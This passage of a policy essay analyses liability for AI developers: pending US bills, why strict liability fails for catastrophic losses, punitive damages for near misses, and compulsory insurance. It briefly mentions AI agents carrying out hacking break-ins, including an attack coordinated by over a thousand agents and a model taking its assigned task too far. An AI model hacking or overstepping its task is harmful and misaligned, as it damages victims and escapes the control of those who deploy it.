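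On September 29, AI executives signed a White House statement that each company is responsible for developing its technology safely. President Trump called it "morally binding". A victim might cite the statement as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but it creates no new right to compensation.

*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on October 1 that Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Chris Murphy (Democrat, Connecticut) had introduced a bill to change the hacking statute and make the operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the main provisions of the bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act. An operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would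 be liable if it failed to build in reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute both.

Under the "should have known" standard, a developer cannot escape liability by not testing. Murphy has also raised the possibility of prison for executives. A prison sentence works even when a company has no money left, but prosecutors would have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. Liability under the bill still depends on whether the safeguards were reasonable, so a careful developer pays nothing for break-ins that its safeguards fail to prevent. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not help a patient who got a wrong dose.

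Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would go further by making developers pay for harm their agents do, even if the developers took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The Act would close the gap Weil describes and give developers a reason to fund safety research that no court would require. It could also weaken a deployer's incentive to supervise its agents if the developer always paid, unless courts could divide the damages between them.

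The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, published a model bill in July that would also make frontier developers strictly liable. According to the institute's summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026), the bill would cancel contracts that force other companies to reimburse a developer for claims, and would give victims six years to sue from the day they discover the injury. The time limit would help victims of break-ins that go unnoticed for months. The ban on reimbursement would stop a developer from passing the cost to a start-up that can't prevent the harm, but it would also block sensible agreements with a hospital chain that insists on running an agent unsupervised.

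| Proposal | When the developer would pay | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | It lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known its agent could hack | Introduced in the Senate by October 1, 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Its agent caused harm, even if it took reasonable care | Discussion draft, released October 7, 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Strict liability | Text for legislators to adopt, July 2026 |

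The Senate bill and the other pending bills will lapse in early January unless they become law first. Trahan's discussion draft has no legal force, and she would still have to introduce it as a bill.

### A loss too big to pay for

Strict liability can't make a company pay money it doesn't have. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and its model could cause a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm. Even if every victim sues and wins, the developer can pay at most 5% of the loss (a liability share of 0.05).

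If the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening and $2 billion of safety work would cut that to 0.5%, the work would reduce expected harm by $5 billion, so society should want it done. But the developer's expected payments would fall by only 0.5% of $50 billion, or $250 million, so strict liability gives it no financial reason to do the work. A negligence rule wouldn't either, because escaping liability altogether would save the developer only 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million.

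Negligence liability can still lead a developer to take cheaper precautions. If the same reduction in risk cost $400 million and a court would require it, the developer would pay for it under negligence to avoid $500 million in expected damages. Under strict liability, it wouldn't pay, because it would save only $250 million.

The limit also removes the reward for making a catastrophe smaller. An emergency shutdown system might reduce the loss from $1 trillion to $200 billion, but the developer would lose its $50 billion either way.

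These figures are illustrative. Victims could also collect from the value of the business, so a developer worth $500 billion might in principle cover half the loss. But a catastrophe would probably destroy much of that value, and some of the worst outcomes could leave no working courts to award damages. The largest device settlements in the record, $2.5 billion for the ASR hip and $1.6 billion for Essure, were far less than Johnson & Johnson and Bayer could pay.

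### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed that if courts can't collect damages after a catastrophe, they should collect them earlier, when a similar failure causes a smaller accident that the developer can pay for. The developer would owe punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, to cover the larger harm it had risked. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

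In the example, the catastrophe's expected harm is $10 billion, and the developer expects to pay only $500 million of it, which leaves a gap of $9.5 billion. Suppose the same weakness in the model has a 50% chance of causing a near miss first. Punitive damages of $19 billion for the near miss would close the gap, because they add $9.5 billion to the developer's expected liability. If the $2 billion of safety work halves the chance of both events, it now saves the developer an expected $5 billion, the same as it saves society.

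The method depends on near misses being fairly common, because courts can impose punitive damages before a catastrophe only if a near miss comes first. If the chance of a near miss were only 5%, the damages would have to be $190 billion, but the developer could pay only $50 billion. The safety work would then save the developer only $1.5 billion, less than the work would cost.

A court would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Experts disagree widely about the risk of an AI catastrophe, and the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins show how hard it would be to define a near miss. An attack coordinated by more than a thousand agents looks closer to a near miss than a single model taking its assigned task too far. But no one can say with confidence whether either incident made a trillion-dollar loss 1% or 0.001% likely, and damages based on those two estimates would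 differ by a factor of a thousand.

The Constitution also limits punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said few awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be valid. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, an award of $19 billion would be 1,900 times the loss. The Court has let judges consider potential harm, but in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it barred juries from punishing a company directly for injuries to people outside the case. The largest awards Weil proposes would probably require the Court to relax these limits.

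The most serious safety objection to such damages is that they would discourage developers from looking for near misses. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records and published what it found. A developer facing billions in damages for each discovery might keep fewer records and search them less. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep and search records, and by lowering the damages for companies that promptly report their own incidents. The reduction would have to be large, since reporting would alert some victims who would otherwise never have known they had a claim.

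### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage required for models that could pose more danger. This would make more money available to victims and give the insurer a reason to check the developer's safety. Developers would pay premiums before anyone gets hurt, so the expense could influence managers who might have left by the time a lawsuit ends.

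Insurance wouldn't restore the full incentive. If the developer in the example bought $50 billion of cover on top of its $50 billion of assets, victims could collect 10% of the loss instead of 5%. A fair premium for that cover would be at least $500 million, and the safety work would cut it by $250 million. Including the $250 million it would save without insurance, the developer would save $500 million by doing safety work that costs $2 billion.

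Even $50 billion of cover may be more than insurers would sell. American nuclear plants must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund for larger accidents, but together these provide only about $16 billion, and federal law caps the industry's liability at roughly that amount. AI insurers also lack the decades of operating records that nuclear insurers have. With almost no record of catastrophic losses, they might set premiums by guesswork and barely lower them for developers who make real safety improvements.

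A strict insurance requirement could still affect safety by stopping a release, because a developer that couldn't find affordable coverage for a model couldn't legally deploy it. Critics object that this would let insurers decide which models reach the public, and that a few cautious insurers could keep out useful products. Insurers' judgment would be worth having only if they employed people who could test the models. The government would also need its own estimate of how much harm each model could do to set the required amount of coverage.
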